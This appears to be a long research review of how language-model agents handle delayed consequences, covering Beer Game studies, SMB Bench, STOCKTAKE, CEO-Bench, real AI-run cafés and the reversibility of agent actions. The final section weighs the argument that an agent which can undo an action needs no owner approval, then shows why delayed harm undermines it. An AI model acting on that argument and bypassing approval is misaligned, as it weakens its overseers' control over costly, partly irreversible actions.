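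Over 20 weeks, the students' average cost was $3,207. The best set-up averaged $652, which is 80% less. It used the strongest model in the study, told all four agents what customers were buying that week, and limited how much each agent could spend. Most of the saving came from the model, which averaged $728 without help. GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 without help, and the older GPT-4o mini averaged $7,093, more than twice the students' cost.

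It is unclear which model did best, because the text names Qwen-3 4B but the table of 20-week costs lists Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. This matters because Long and colleagues attribute the improvement to newer models' ability to reason step by step, and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct is not a reasoning model.

A few very bad games also raise the students' average. The researchers left out one game that cost $208,920, and the other 11 cost between $696 and $8,785, with a median of $1,735. The best set-up's cost was 62% below this median, and the best student team came within 7% of that set-up. GPT-5 mini's cost was a third lower than the student average but higher than the median.

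The more serious problem for a business is that the same set-up could do well in one run and badly in the next. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times in a 25-week game, with the same prompts and customer demand every time:

| Model, without help | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
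| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |

A company that paid $3,900 the first time it tried GPT-5 mini could pay more than twice as much the next time, even if nothing outside the models had changed.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how a stage's orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues also compared orders for the same week across repeated games. Suppose that in week 15 of three identical games, the retailer orders 8, 8 and 9 cases, while the factory orders 0, 12 and 30. The retailer's orders are nearly the same each time, but the factory's vary too much for anyone to plan around them.

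This growing spread has been called "agent bullwhip". The spread can grow from one stage to the next in the same week, and from one week to the next at the same stage. Both happened in the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B. The retailer's orders varied little, while those of the distributor and the factory varied the most. The spread also widened as the game went on, because a slightly different order in week 3 left the agent with different stock in week 6, which led it to make a different decision.

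If customer demand varied too, an order could change for two reasons. The researchers separate them with the law of total variance:

variance of orders = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance of orders within one demand pattern

The first part of the variance comes from customer demand, and the second comes from the agents' decisions. Suppose customers are equally likely to want 4 or 8 cases a week. An agent orders 5 cases on average when demand is 4 and 11 when it is 8, with a standard deviation of 2 at both levels. The two averages are each 3 cases from the overall mean of 8, so demand contributes 3² = 9 to the variance. The agent's decisions contribute 2² = 4, for a total of 13. A perfect forecast of demand would not reduce the part that comes from decisions.

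To isolate the effect of ordering decisions, Long and colleagues held customer demand constant at four cases a week. The spread between runs still increased over time and further up the supply chain.

They use a simplified mathematical model to show how this can happen. Each stage forecasts its incoming orders by exponential smoothing with weight λ, and orders enough to keep its stock plus goods on order at θ weeks' worth of forecast demand. A common choice for θ is the delivery time plus one week. If incoming orders vary independently from week to week, each stage multiplies their variance by

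1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With λ = 0.1 and a three-week delivery time, θ is 4. If an incoming order is ten cases larger than expected, the forecast rises by one case. The stage then orders ten cases to replace those it shipped and four more to cover four weeks at the higher rate. The formula gives a factor of 1.97 per stage, so the variance grows at least 15-fold over four stages. With a one-week delivery time, the four-stage factor is about 4.3.

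This rule counts all goods on order, so its amplification comes only from forecasting. A random decision error at one stage spreads the same way, because the next stage treats it as news about demand. Under the three-week settings, if every stage makes independent errors of the same size, the decision part is at least 14 times as large at the factory as at the retailer. The model allows negative orders, and the researchers don't claim that language models follow its rule.

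### Voting, spending caps and training

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order. The runs continued to vary widely, and some orders were still extreme.

Because demand and delivery times were fixed, the game itself involved no chance. The 30 runs still differed, so the model's answers must sometimes have been split closely enough for the vote to produce different orders from the same figures. After that, the runs had different stock and backlogs. Long and colleagues conclude that the model has no stable rule for managing stock. It overreacts to backlogs or neglects goods on order, and it repeats those mistakes when asked again.

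A spending cap limits the damage without correcting the model's reasoning. In the 20-week game, a cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the strongest model. In the 25-week game, where small differences had longer to grow, the cap cut the strongest model's average cost by 22% and the cost of its most expensive run by 45%. The standard deviation of its costs fell from 26% to 12% of the average.

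The cap was twice the total customer demand. In the standard 25-week game, customers want 184 cases, so each agent could spend enough to buy 368. A real company would have to set its cap before it knew demand. If demand then tripled, the cap would block orders it needed, and a cap high enough for any possible demand would rarely stop panic ordering.

Training gave the best results. Long and colleagues had one model play all four roles in simulated games with random demand, and trained it on the resulting costs with GRPO, which compares runs with one another. On the standard game, whose demand pattern differed from those in training, the average cost of Qwen-3 4B fell from $1,585 to $952, and the standard deviation fell from 26% to 13% of the average. The most expensive run after training cost $1,353, less than the average before it. Adding a cap to the trained model helped only a little more.

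The scoring that worked best charged each order only with the later costs of the stage that placed it, although the paper presents the training as based on system-wide costs. A shared model linked the stages by learning from all four positions at once. When the researchers trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Sharing the model therefore seems to explain the improvement, though the shared model also had four times as many decisions to learn from. Independent companies in a real supply chain might be unwilling to pool their records this way.

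### Why other studies found human-like biases

Two other studies are less favorable to language models. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on several inventory tasks, and all five produced the bullwhip effect in the Beer Game. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only one with no sign of a common human bias in a simpler task, where a seller orders once for a single period, but it had the largest order swings and the highest cost in the Beer Game. Ordering every week while earlier orders are still on the way evidently takes a different skill from choosing a sensible quantity once.

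In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran 32 games of 20 weeks with each set-up, using models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. When all four agents used the same model, order variance increased by 74% to 82% up the chain. In every set-up, the agents reduced their orders less for a case on its way than for a case on the shelf, a bias Sterman's players had also shown. A simple ordering formula that followed recent demand and counted incoming shipments showed neither this bias nor a statistically significant bullwhip effect.

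These findings are compatible with those of Long and colleagues, who also saw order swings get larger further up the supply chain. A team of agents can run up lower costs in the game than a team of students and still overreact. The studies differ mainly in emphasis. Long and colleagues compare agents' costs with people's, while the other two studies test agents for human biases.

The choice of model explains part of the remaining difference. Zhao and colleagues tested no models designed for step-by-step reasoning, and Long and colleagues found that older models did worse than students. Jiang and colleagues tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1's costs were 35% lower than DeepSeek-V3's, and GPT-5's were 12% lower than GPT-4.1's, but both reasoning models still neglected goods on order.

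When Jiang and colleagues upgraded a single agent above the retailer to a reasoning model, that agent's own costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. The upgraded agent was optimizing its own stage, but its orders were the demand that another stage had to meet. The result also reflects the instructions, which told each agent to minimize cost using its own local information.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Long and colleagues changed the goal from minimizing total costs to minimizing a weighted average of backlog and stock costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. The paper describes the effect on more advanced models as negligible, but its table shows cost increases of 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the strongest model. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest cost of the four models in the study by Jiang and colleagues when agents shared no information, but a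 version of it broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases under the prompts used by Long and colleagues.

Agents also overreacted less when they had more information. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, giving agents information about their partners cut one measure of amplification for Qwen-2.5-72B from 13.8 to 4.5. With the same information, GPT-4o started copying its partners' orders, which removed nearly all the amplification but also kept the model from trying other strategies. Jiang and colleagues found that showing every stage's stock and backlog reduced order variance for all four models and cut total costs by 9% for GPT-4.1 and 27% for GPT-5.

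More information didn't always help. Long and colleagues found that telling agents the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Showing agents the goods on order gave little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. In theory, an agent needs exactly this information under delay, since it is part of the augmented state, but the agent still has to subtract its outstanding orders correctly.

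### What students and a fixed game leave open

Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers performed similarly in the Beer Game. But the student average comes from only 11 games, so a few more good or bad ones could change it a lot. Students also have little time to learn during the game, while a manager may have years of experience with the same suppliers.

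Beating students doesn't show that a language model is better than a few lines of code that count goods on order, and such a rule would be a tougher comparison. Sterman's benchmark rule ran up a tenth of the costs of his human teams, while the best language-model set-up ran up a fifth of the student average. This comparison is rough because the players and the length of the game were different, and Sterman had tuned his rule to the game.

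The game is also famous, and descriptions of it may be in a model's training data, including the jump in demand from four to eight cases, which has been in print for decades. The example prompt from Long and colleagues mentions the game by name. Training used other demand patterns, which makes the trained model's improvement more convincing, but the game's structure and delivery times stayed the same.

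A real supply chain can fail in ways the game leaves out. The game's factory has unlimited capacity, and customers wait for late beer instead of buying elsewhere. The costs per case never change, so a shortage can't bankrupt a supplier or end a contract. An agent that learned to accept backlogs in the game could permanently lose customers in a real shop.

Thirty runs are also too few to reliably catch rare disasters. If a failure happens in one game in 20, there is a 21% chance that it won't appear in any of 30 runs. For a failure that happens in one game in ten, the chance is still about 4%. A single exception can be expensive, as in the students' discarded game, which cost $208,920.

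## How language-model agents handle delayed consequences

In the Beer Game, an agent chooses one number a week. An agent running a business also has to work out why its figures have changed. Suppose a shop raises its prices and loses customers over the following month. Its agent could fail to notice the fall in sales, or notice it and blame the weather. It could also write in its notes that the new prices are driving customers away, but leave them unchanged.

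These failures need different remedies, but the final profit doesn't show which one occurred, so several recent simulations compare what agents write down with what they do next.

### A wholesaler whose customers cut their orders

Bansal and colleagues built their simulated produce wholesaler, SMB Bench, at Oro AI, a company in San Francisco. The agent buys 18 to 20 perishable products to sell to walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering accounts. When stock runs short on the morning of a delivery, the wholesaler can buy the missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the usual price. The agent decides in advance which accounts and products qualify for these purchases.

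Preventing a shortage to protect future orders often loses money on the day, so an agent that looks only at that day's figures will turn down purchases that would be profitable over time. Suppose a case of lettuce costs a wholesaler $20 and a restaurant pays $26 for it. If the wholesaler is one case short and buys a replacement locally for $50, it loses $24 on the sale. But if the shortage would have made the restaurant order one case a day less from then on, the wholesaler would have lost $6 a day, so the purchase breaks even after four days.

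Each of the six businesses comes in three versions, which look identical to the agent on the first morning. In the normal version, a short delivery has no lasting effect. In the customer-loss version, accounts that receive too little cut their later orders, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce an account's volume by two thirds. In the supplier-shock version, accounts react the same way, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable for orders placed from day 21. Comparing the versions shows whether an agent is responding to a delayed effect or would have changed its behavior anyway.

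The researchers started with 42 candidate tasks and kept 18. They kept a type of problem only if ignoring it cost at least 0.25% of revenue in four of the six businesses and the agent could do something about it. Some types, including a fall in outside demand and a drop in supplier quality, did too little damage to qualify. The benchmark therefore tests delayed effects that are worth noticing, but it doesn't measure how often a real wholesaler faces them.

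Sixteen models produced 859 valid runs. The table gives average profit per quarter for some of the models and for the Fixed Buying Rule, which orders by the same formula every morning.

| Buyer | All tasks | Normal quarters | Changed quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
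| Fixed Buying Rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Only the top three models beat the rule on average. Claude Fable 5.2's lead came almost entirely from the normal quarters, and it was only $48 ahead in the quarters when short deliveries had lasting effects. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched the rule in normal quarters but fell almost $8,000 behind in the others. A second program, which follows wholesalers' usual practices and protects every account from the start, earned $10,795, more than any model.

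The Fixed Buying Rule does not adjust for the customers that shortages drive away, but it orders enough to avoid many shortages. All nine models that the researchers studied closely bought 5% to 42% less produce than the rule, and the runs that bought less earned less.

### Diagnosis without action

The models failed most clearly at keeping products in stock. In 136 cases, a model wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, but it kept ordering too little, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

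Lost customers were harder to diagnose because the damage came weeks after its cause. The researchers examined 323 quarters in which short deliveries made accounts cut later orders. In 69 of these (21.4%), the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the drop in orders. It also protected all six accounts within three mornings of that note in only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7%).

Most runs never recorded the explanation, and most of those that did failed to act on it quickly. Grok 4.7 recorded it in 26 runs but never acted on it within three days. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 mistakenly attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and did not switch protection on until day 71.

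The 3.7% figure makes the models look worse than they were. Gemini 4 Argon had protected every account by day 14 in all its customer-loss quarters, so it had little left to discover or correct. The written record is also incomplete, so some models may have understood the problem without the record showing it. In 91 cases, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol explained in their notebooks why they had held back an order, but the reasoning summaries that OpenAI supplied left out the reason.

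An increase in protection doesn't prove that an agent has learned. Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of protected orders by 13 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 of the customer-loss quarters, but by 26 points in normal quarters, where there was nothing to learn. None of the models reliably increased protection more in the customer-loss quarters than in the normal ones over that period.

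One run shows how an agent can work out the cause of a delayed consequence. Gemini 4 Argon protected two accounts on day 2 and left four exposed. On day 10, it saw that the exposed accounts had cut their orders by about half while the protected ones had not, and it protected the other four that morning. The two protected accounts served as a comparison group, although the agent hadn't chosen them at random.

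Grok 4.7 found no sign in eight days of records that shortages reduced later orders, so it decided to leave protection off until it saw customers leaving. It reached this conclusion in both the normal and the customer-loss versions of the business. In the customer-loss version, its exposed accounts shrank to between 11% and 20% of their usual volume. On the last day, its notes still listed customers' sensitivity to shortages as unverified. Eight days were too few to rule out an effect that takes weeks to build up, and the agent could get the evidence it was waiting for only by losing customers.

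### Replaying the missed orders

Ignoring its own plan may help a model, because the plan could have been bad. SMB Bench can check this because its simulator can return to any earlier morning and repeat the same random events. Zhang's survey of credit assignment recommends this test.

The researchers examined 50 cases in which a product had been out of stock for at least a quarter of the week's opening hours and the model had written in its notes that it should order more. GPT-6 Astra had raised its orders in 3 of 26 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 5 of 24. The researchers then replayed the episodes with orders that followed the notes.

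The value of the business at the end of the quarter rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales, a large gain for a wholesaler whose profit is normally about 3% of sales. This shows that the plans were good, at least under the simulator's rules, but not why the models failed to follow them.

### Protection withdrawn after one order

An agent can also act too readily. In one supplier-shock quarter, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that the researchers later trained, had correctly protected its accounts. One account then received fewer onions than it had ordered, but still placed a normal order next time. The model concluded that shortages did not put customers off after all, and that buying onions locally was a waste of money.

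Over two days, the model made 31 calls withdrawing protection. The accounts went short by 441 kg of produce over the quarter, the estimated loss of future orders was $4,177, and the business finished $13,913 down. One normal order was weak evidence against weeks of earlier analysis. The model did not allow for the possibility that a customer might order normally once by chance or take longer to react.

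### What training changed

Bansal and colleagues first tried to train a model on single mornings of onion ordering. Its daily scores rose, but its profit over 90 days fell because large onion orders filled the storeroom and used up cash needed for other products. The daily score, an early indicator, stopped predicting 90-day profit once training had pushed the score up.

They then trained Qwen3.8-27B on the ends of quarters. They restored other models' runs to their state on a morning between days 60 and 85, and had Qwen finish each quarter four times from there. An attempt earned a reward only if it ended with more profit than the original run. Because the attempt and the original run faced the same random events from that morning on, comparing them was much less noisy than comparing separate quarters.

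The final test used a business that was not used in training. The trained and untrained models received the same instructions, which were to protect every account starting on the first morning and rarely turn protection off.

| Over 12 test quarters each | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times it withdrew protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters losing more than $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| How often it recognized that stockouts hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
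| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made the model more consistent but didn't noticeably improve its diagnosis. The researchers had already put the main lesson about customers in the instructions, so the test shows that a model can learn to stick to a policy but not that it can discover one.

The $1,489 gain in profit has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. On another business, which the researchers had used to develop the instructions, the trained model was $1,203 ahead, but that lead depended on a score of −$25,000 for one run of the untrained model that stopped early. In the quarters that both models completed, the untrained model earned slightly more.

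Keeping every promise to customers was also expensive. The trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of that money went on local purchases made while suppliers had affordable offers that the model didn't use. Deliveries took longer than a day, but the model held less than a day's stock on average, partly because it was instructed to keep stocks of quickly discounted products low. In five of the 12 quarters, it ran so short of cash that some of the promised local purchases failed.

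### When the response costs more than the problem

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is a test designed to measure an agent's diagnosis and actions separately. The agent orders one product for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Problems can arise in six areas that it can't observe directly: demand, a supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and a canal on the shipping route. The agent sees symptoms, such as longer waits at the port, and must write down what it thinks is happening before each order.

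Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the next week. Each unit a customer wants but can't get costs $20. An agent that spots a problem early can usually solve it cheaply, but if it orders stock for a problem that soon passes, it pays for units it doesn't need.

The agent can't change the hidden events, so it doesn't have to work out whether it caused them. This makes the diagnosis easier than in SMB Bench and lets the researchers give every policy the same 26 weeks.

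They score each agent between two programs. The lower one orders up to a fixed stock level every week and ignores all symptoms. The upper one reads the same dashboard as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the action with the lowest average cost. The score is

(cost of the simple rule − agent's cost) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the upper program)

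In one episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the upper program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 of a possible $2,169, which gives a score of 0.26. An agent that does worse than the simple rule gets a negative score.

Four models played 50 episodes each:

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average score | Episodes cheaper than the simple rule | Diagnosed problem weeks that still ended in a stockout |
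|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 | 26% |

All four agents identified most problems, usually within a week, but two did worse on average than a rule that ignores every symptom. DeepSeek beat that rule in more than half its episodes, but very large losses in a few others pulled its average below zero.

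In the weeks that each agent diagnosed correctly, Grok had the lowest rate of stockouts and Claude the highest, even though Claude had a much better score. An agent can keep its shelves full by paying too much for stock, and a count of stockouts doesn't measure that overspending.

Claude did too little in an episode where the port was congested while demand rose. It diagnosed the congestion but stopped ordering by sea because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck in the same congestion. Players of the Beer Game tend to forget goods on order, but Claude counted on goods that could not arrive in time. It ended with four weeks of empty shelves, each week costing $660 to $823.

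DeepSeek overreacted when the canal closed for two weeks. It fixed its freight price for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 units, although customers wanted about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way. It was still paying for the extra stock after the canal reopened, and finished with a score of −1.45.

A single model can both overreact and underreact. In each of the nine episodes in which Claude scored below zero, it spent more on air freight than it lost in total relative to the simple rule. About nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption, so it was mostly overreacting to real problems rather than to noise. GPT-5.4 more often did nothing. In 87% of the episodes with a spike in freight prices, it never used the option to lock in its price.

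Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting, not at diagnosis. Their evidence supports this only in part. The upper program knows the exact probability that each problem will start, continue or end, while the models get a description in words. An agent may know that the canal is closed but not whether to prepare for two weeks or eight. Ordering too much would then result from missing knowledge as well as poor follow-through.

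The detection rate is also a fairly lenient measure because it doesn't penalize false alarms. A model that blamed all six factors every week would score 100%. The stockout rates need careful interpretation too, because models noticed severe problems more often than mild ones, and severe problems cause stockouts more often whatever the agent does.

The choice of episodes also matters. The two researchers, who both work at the company QpiAI, picked the 50 episodes from a pool of 200. They left out those in which the two reference programs cost nearly the same, and deliberately included many with several problems at once. In episodes with fewer disruptions, a model that overreacts might do better because it would have less to react to, or worse because it would react to problems that didn't exist.

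### Longer simulations

Some mistakes may take longer than a quarter or half a year to show. CEO-Bench, a startup simulation by Chen and colleagues at Princeton, runs for 500 days. Each of 16 models got $1 million and three attempts. In the July 2026 results, only three models finished their best run above their starting balance: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The results don't include the newer models that lead SMB Bench.

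The models were less reliable than the best run suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other attempts. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point in its best run but ended with $33,000.

A program with fixed prices and a few simple rules made $15.8 million, more than any model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose the program's settings by trying many in the simulator, whereas an agent has to learn the business while running it. The result still shows that the business could make money without any clever reaction to events.

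Every week, Chen and colleagues also asked the agents to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors in the first month than three models that went bankrupt. This suggests that stronger agents understand the delays better, though five models are too few to separate that skill from general ability.

When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished with more money than it started with. They take this as a sign that models struggle even with short-term goals. But in this business, costs come first and revenue follows weeks later, so 50 days may leave little time for spending to pay off.

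In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models manage a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days and reported each model's best run. They took the store's 96 products from real grocery records, choosing those with the most complete data. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the store open for the full period, and both finished below the starting budget of 30,000, with net worths of 24,351 and 10,121 respectively.

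The reference policy reached 131,510, but it could read information that the agents couldn't see. The gap between its result and theirs therefore combines the effects of missing information and the agents' failures to act, a problem STOCKTAKE was designed to avoid.

Choosing a supplier in RetailBench is a good test of how agents handle delayed feedback. An agent sees a supplier's price at once, but poor quality shows up only later, in returns and bad reviews. Across all runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best one 22% of the time. GPT-5.5 checked every relevant type of information before 97% of its orders and price changes, but its prices still differed from the estimated best price by 18% on average.

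Zhang and colleagues also count how often an agent acts again on the same product within a week. GPT-5.5 did so for 44% of products, DeepSeek for 73% and the reference policy for 99%. The researchers treat a higher rate as better because it suggests that the agent is checking on its earlier decisions. But an agent that overshoots also acts again quickly, so a high rate could reflect either careful follow-up or impatience.

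An agent can also forget why it failed if it doesn't write down the cause. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a simulation from the company Collinear AI, agents run a startup for a year. About a third of the available jobs come from clients who secretly increase the work after the agent accepts, so the agent almost always misses the deadline. The agent can identify these clients only from repeated failures, and it sees just its last 20 turns and its own notes. In two thirds of the runs, the agent never noted any of these clients as one to avoid. Half of the 12 models accepted these jobs more often than if they had chosen at random.

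Agents that try to keep notes can also fail to save them. In SMB Bench, the simulator rejects any note above a size limit and returns an instruction to split it. Gemini 4 Argon often did not split the note, and in 15 of its 54 runs it went at least 40 days in a row without saving anything.

Human-designed strategies also lead in Business Arena, the simulated cross-border shop. Pan and colleagues found that 51% of runs by 15 models lost money, and that the best expert-written strategy earned more than twice the best model's average. That strategy used only information available to the agents. It updated its demand estimates from sales and stock records, then used the same estimates to set prices, advertising and orders. Many of the failures above came from doing these things separately.

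### Real shops and cafés

Almost all the evidence on delayed consequences comes from simulations. A real business can't run the same quarter twice, and the few businesses that agents have run had no comparison group. Pan and colleagues give this as one reason for testing agents in a simulator first.

The most useful real case is the Stockholm café that Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of. In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café's first two weeks as a success. Three days earlier, Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) had reported that the café was heading out of business, having made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Both judgments relied on little data. High set-up costs worsen a new café's early results, and customers curious about the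 AI may improve them, but both effects fade.

By November, the café was still losing money. Tuutti reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the AI model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

With so few sales, it is very hard to learn from daily figures. If the café averages eight purchases a day, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 2.8 purchases, or 35% of the average, compared with 14% for the invented shop. By the same formula, with one false alarm a year, it would take about 34 days to detect a 20% fall, instead of 5.5.

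Poor memory also caused Mona to make ordering mistakes. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the agent forgot past orders once they no longer fit into the text it could read at one time. An agent that forgets its orders can't allow for undelivered goods when it places new ones.

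Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays an example of an agent that identified a problem correctly but responded poorly. The agent, Mona, noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to use in fresh sandwiches.

Other real trials add little evidence about how agents handle delayed consequences. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that another Andon Labs shop had no customers and was losing money fast, but this doesn't show whether the agent misread late results. Project Vend, the vending-machine experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, is better known for the agent's vulnerability to manipulation. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that when the two companies put a machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, people there quickly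 manipulated the agent.

Andon Labs' newest test, Make Me a Million-Bench, was too short to show much about delay. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. In that time, the invented shop wouldn't have complete sales figures for even its first day. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. An agent can win a test this short by spending very little, because spending has hardly any time to pay off.

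## Why being able to undo an action does not make the loop safe

Agents that misread late results would do less damage if they could easily reverse their mistakes. The shop's agent can restore an old budget with one command, so a bad budget seems unlikely to do much harm, and asking the owner to approve each new one seems a waste of time.

A well-known version of this argument comes from Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016) reports that he divided decisions into "one-way doors", which need slow deliberation, and reversible ones, which people should make much faster. Farnam Street's *Unconventional and Determined* (2024) reproduces his reason: after a poor reversible decision, "you don't have to live with the consequences for that long". In his next annual letter to Amazon's shareholders,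 he asked of such decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" A more recent Amazon letter describes a two-way door as a decision the company can reverse with "few (if any) ramifications".

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, apply a similar idea to AI agents. They sort an agent's actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom to allow for each:

| Class | What the agent can undo | Suggested policy |
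|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to undo, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | Everything, by restoring the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | Enough, by a further action with a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing, because no later action can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

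The argument has strengths. If the owner takes a day to approve each budget, every correction comes a day later. The owner may also know no more than the agent about how a new ad will do, because nobody can tell until customers have seen it. Bezos suggested deciding with about 70% of the information one would like to have, since waiting for 90% is usually too slow. An agent that can reverse its mistakes can get the missing information by trying things.

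Bezos wrote that a company has to be good at quickly recognizing bad decisions, which an agent with late and noisy feedback often can't do. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action may do serious harm before anyone makes up for it, and they don't treat reversibility as a substitute for judging how severe a mistake could be.

### Restoring a setting and restoring the world

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state, which is the text it works from and what it believes, from the state of the world. A program can always roll back the agent's state by deleting the latest text, but it can roll back the world only in part, depending on what the agent did.

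The shop's agent can return the budget setting to $1,000 in seconds, but this doesn't recover the money it spent at the higher setting. If it raised prices, customers have already seen the higher prices, and some have bought elsewhere.

Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The agent must already have the authority to write it back without anyone's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A changed price on a public website fails the last requirement as soon as a customer reads it, even though the agent can change the number back.

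### How much harm comes before the reversal

Exposure is the harm that a bad action does before the agent has finished reversing it. If the harm is the same every day,

exposure = harm per day × (feedback lag + detection delay + time to undo)

Suppose one of the agent's changes cuts the shop's sales. Records take seven days to become complete, and reversing the change takes one day. The detection delays below use the earlier formula, assuming one false alarm a year.

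| Lasting fall | Sales lost per day | Feedback lag | Detection delay | Time to undo | Sales lost before the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 7 days | 22.8 days | 1 day | 154 |
| 20% | 10 | 7 days | 5.5 days | 1 day | 135 |
| 30% | 15 | 7 days | 2.3 days | 1 day | 155 |

A 10% fall costs the shop about as much as a 30% fall, because the agent takes almost ten times as long to detect the smaller fall. At $20 a sale, each costs about $3,100.

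The formula overestimates the delay for small falls. With a CUSUM chart tuned to each fall, the losses are about 110, 130 and 158 sales. A 10% fall then causes 70% as many lost sales as a 30% fall, so small faults still do considerable harm.

A faster undo barely helps, because most of the harm happens before the agent detects the problem. Reversing the change instantly would reduce the loss from 154 sales to 149 for the 10% fall, and from 155 to 140 for the 30% fall.

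### When later actions depend on the mistake

The formula also assumes that the agent can reverse the bad action without disturbing anything else. But in the 31 days it takes to detect and reverse a 10% fall, the shop's agent sets about 30 more budgets, some of them in response to the fall.

Suppose the mistake was a price increase that reduces sales by five a day. The agent sees sales below the target and adds $100 to the budget, which brings the five sales back. Total sales now seem normal, so the agent may not look for a fault. If it later discovers the problem and restores only the price, it will overshoot the target by five sales a day. If it restores every setting to its value before the increase, it will also remove a better ad that it introduced in the meantime.

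Waghmare and Sufi tried to undo only an agent's edit to a text file after another writer had changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other writer's work in all four test files. A "three-way merge", which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the other one. When both edits were on the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

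A similar problem arose in Git, which keeps a history of changes to a project's files as a series of "commits". After the agent made a commit, another contributor added one. The usual undo command then removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place.

These tests were small, and the researchers chose them to look for such failures. Files are also an easy case, because software can compare two versions line by line. Nobody can remove the effects of a price increase from a month of customers' decisions in the same way.

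### Losses that outlast the reversal

Exposure includes only the harm done before the agent restores the old setting, but some losses continue afterwards. Suppose one in ten of the 154 lost sales was to a customer who would have come back every month for a year. The shop then loses about 180 further sales from those 15 or so customers, which is more than it lost before the reversal. The same kind of loss can occur when customers cut their orders after short deliveries, as in the wholesale simulation.

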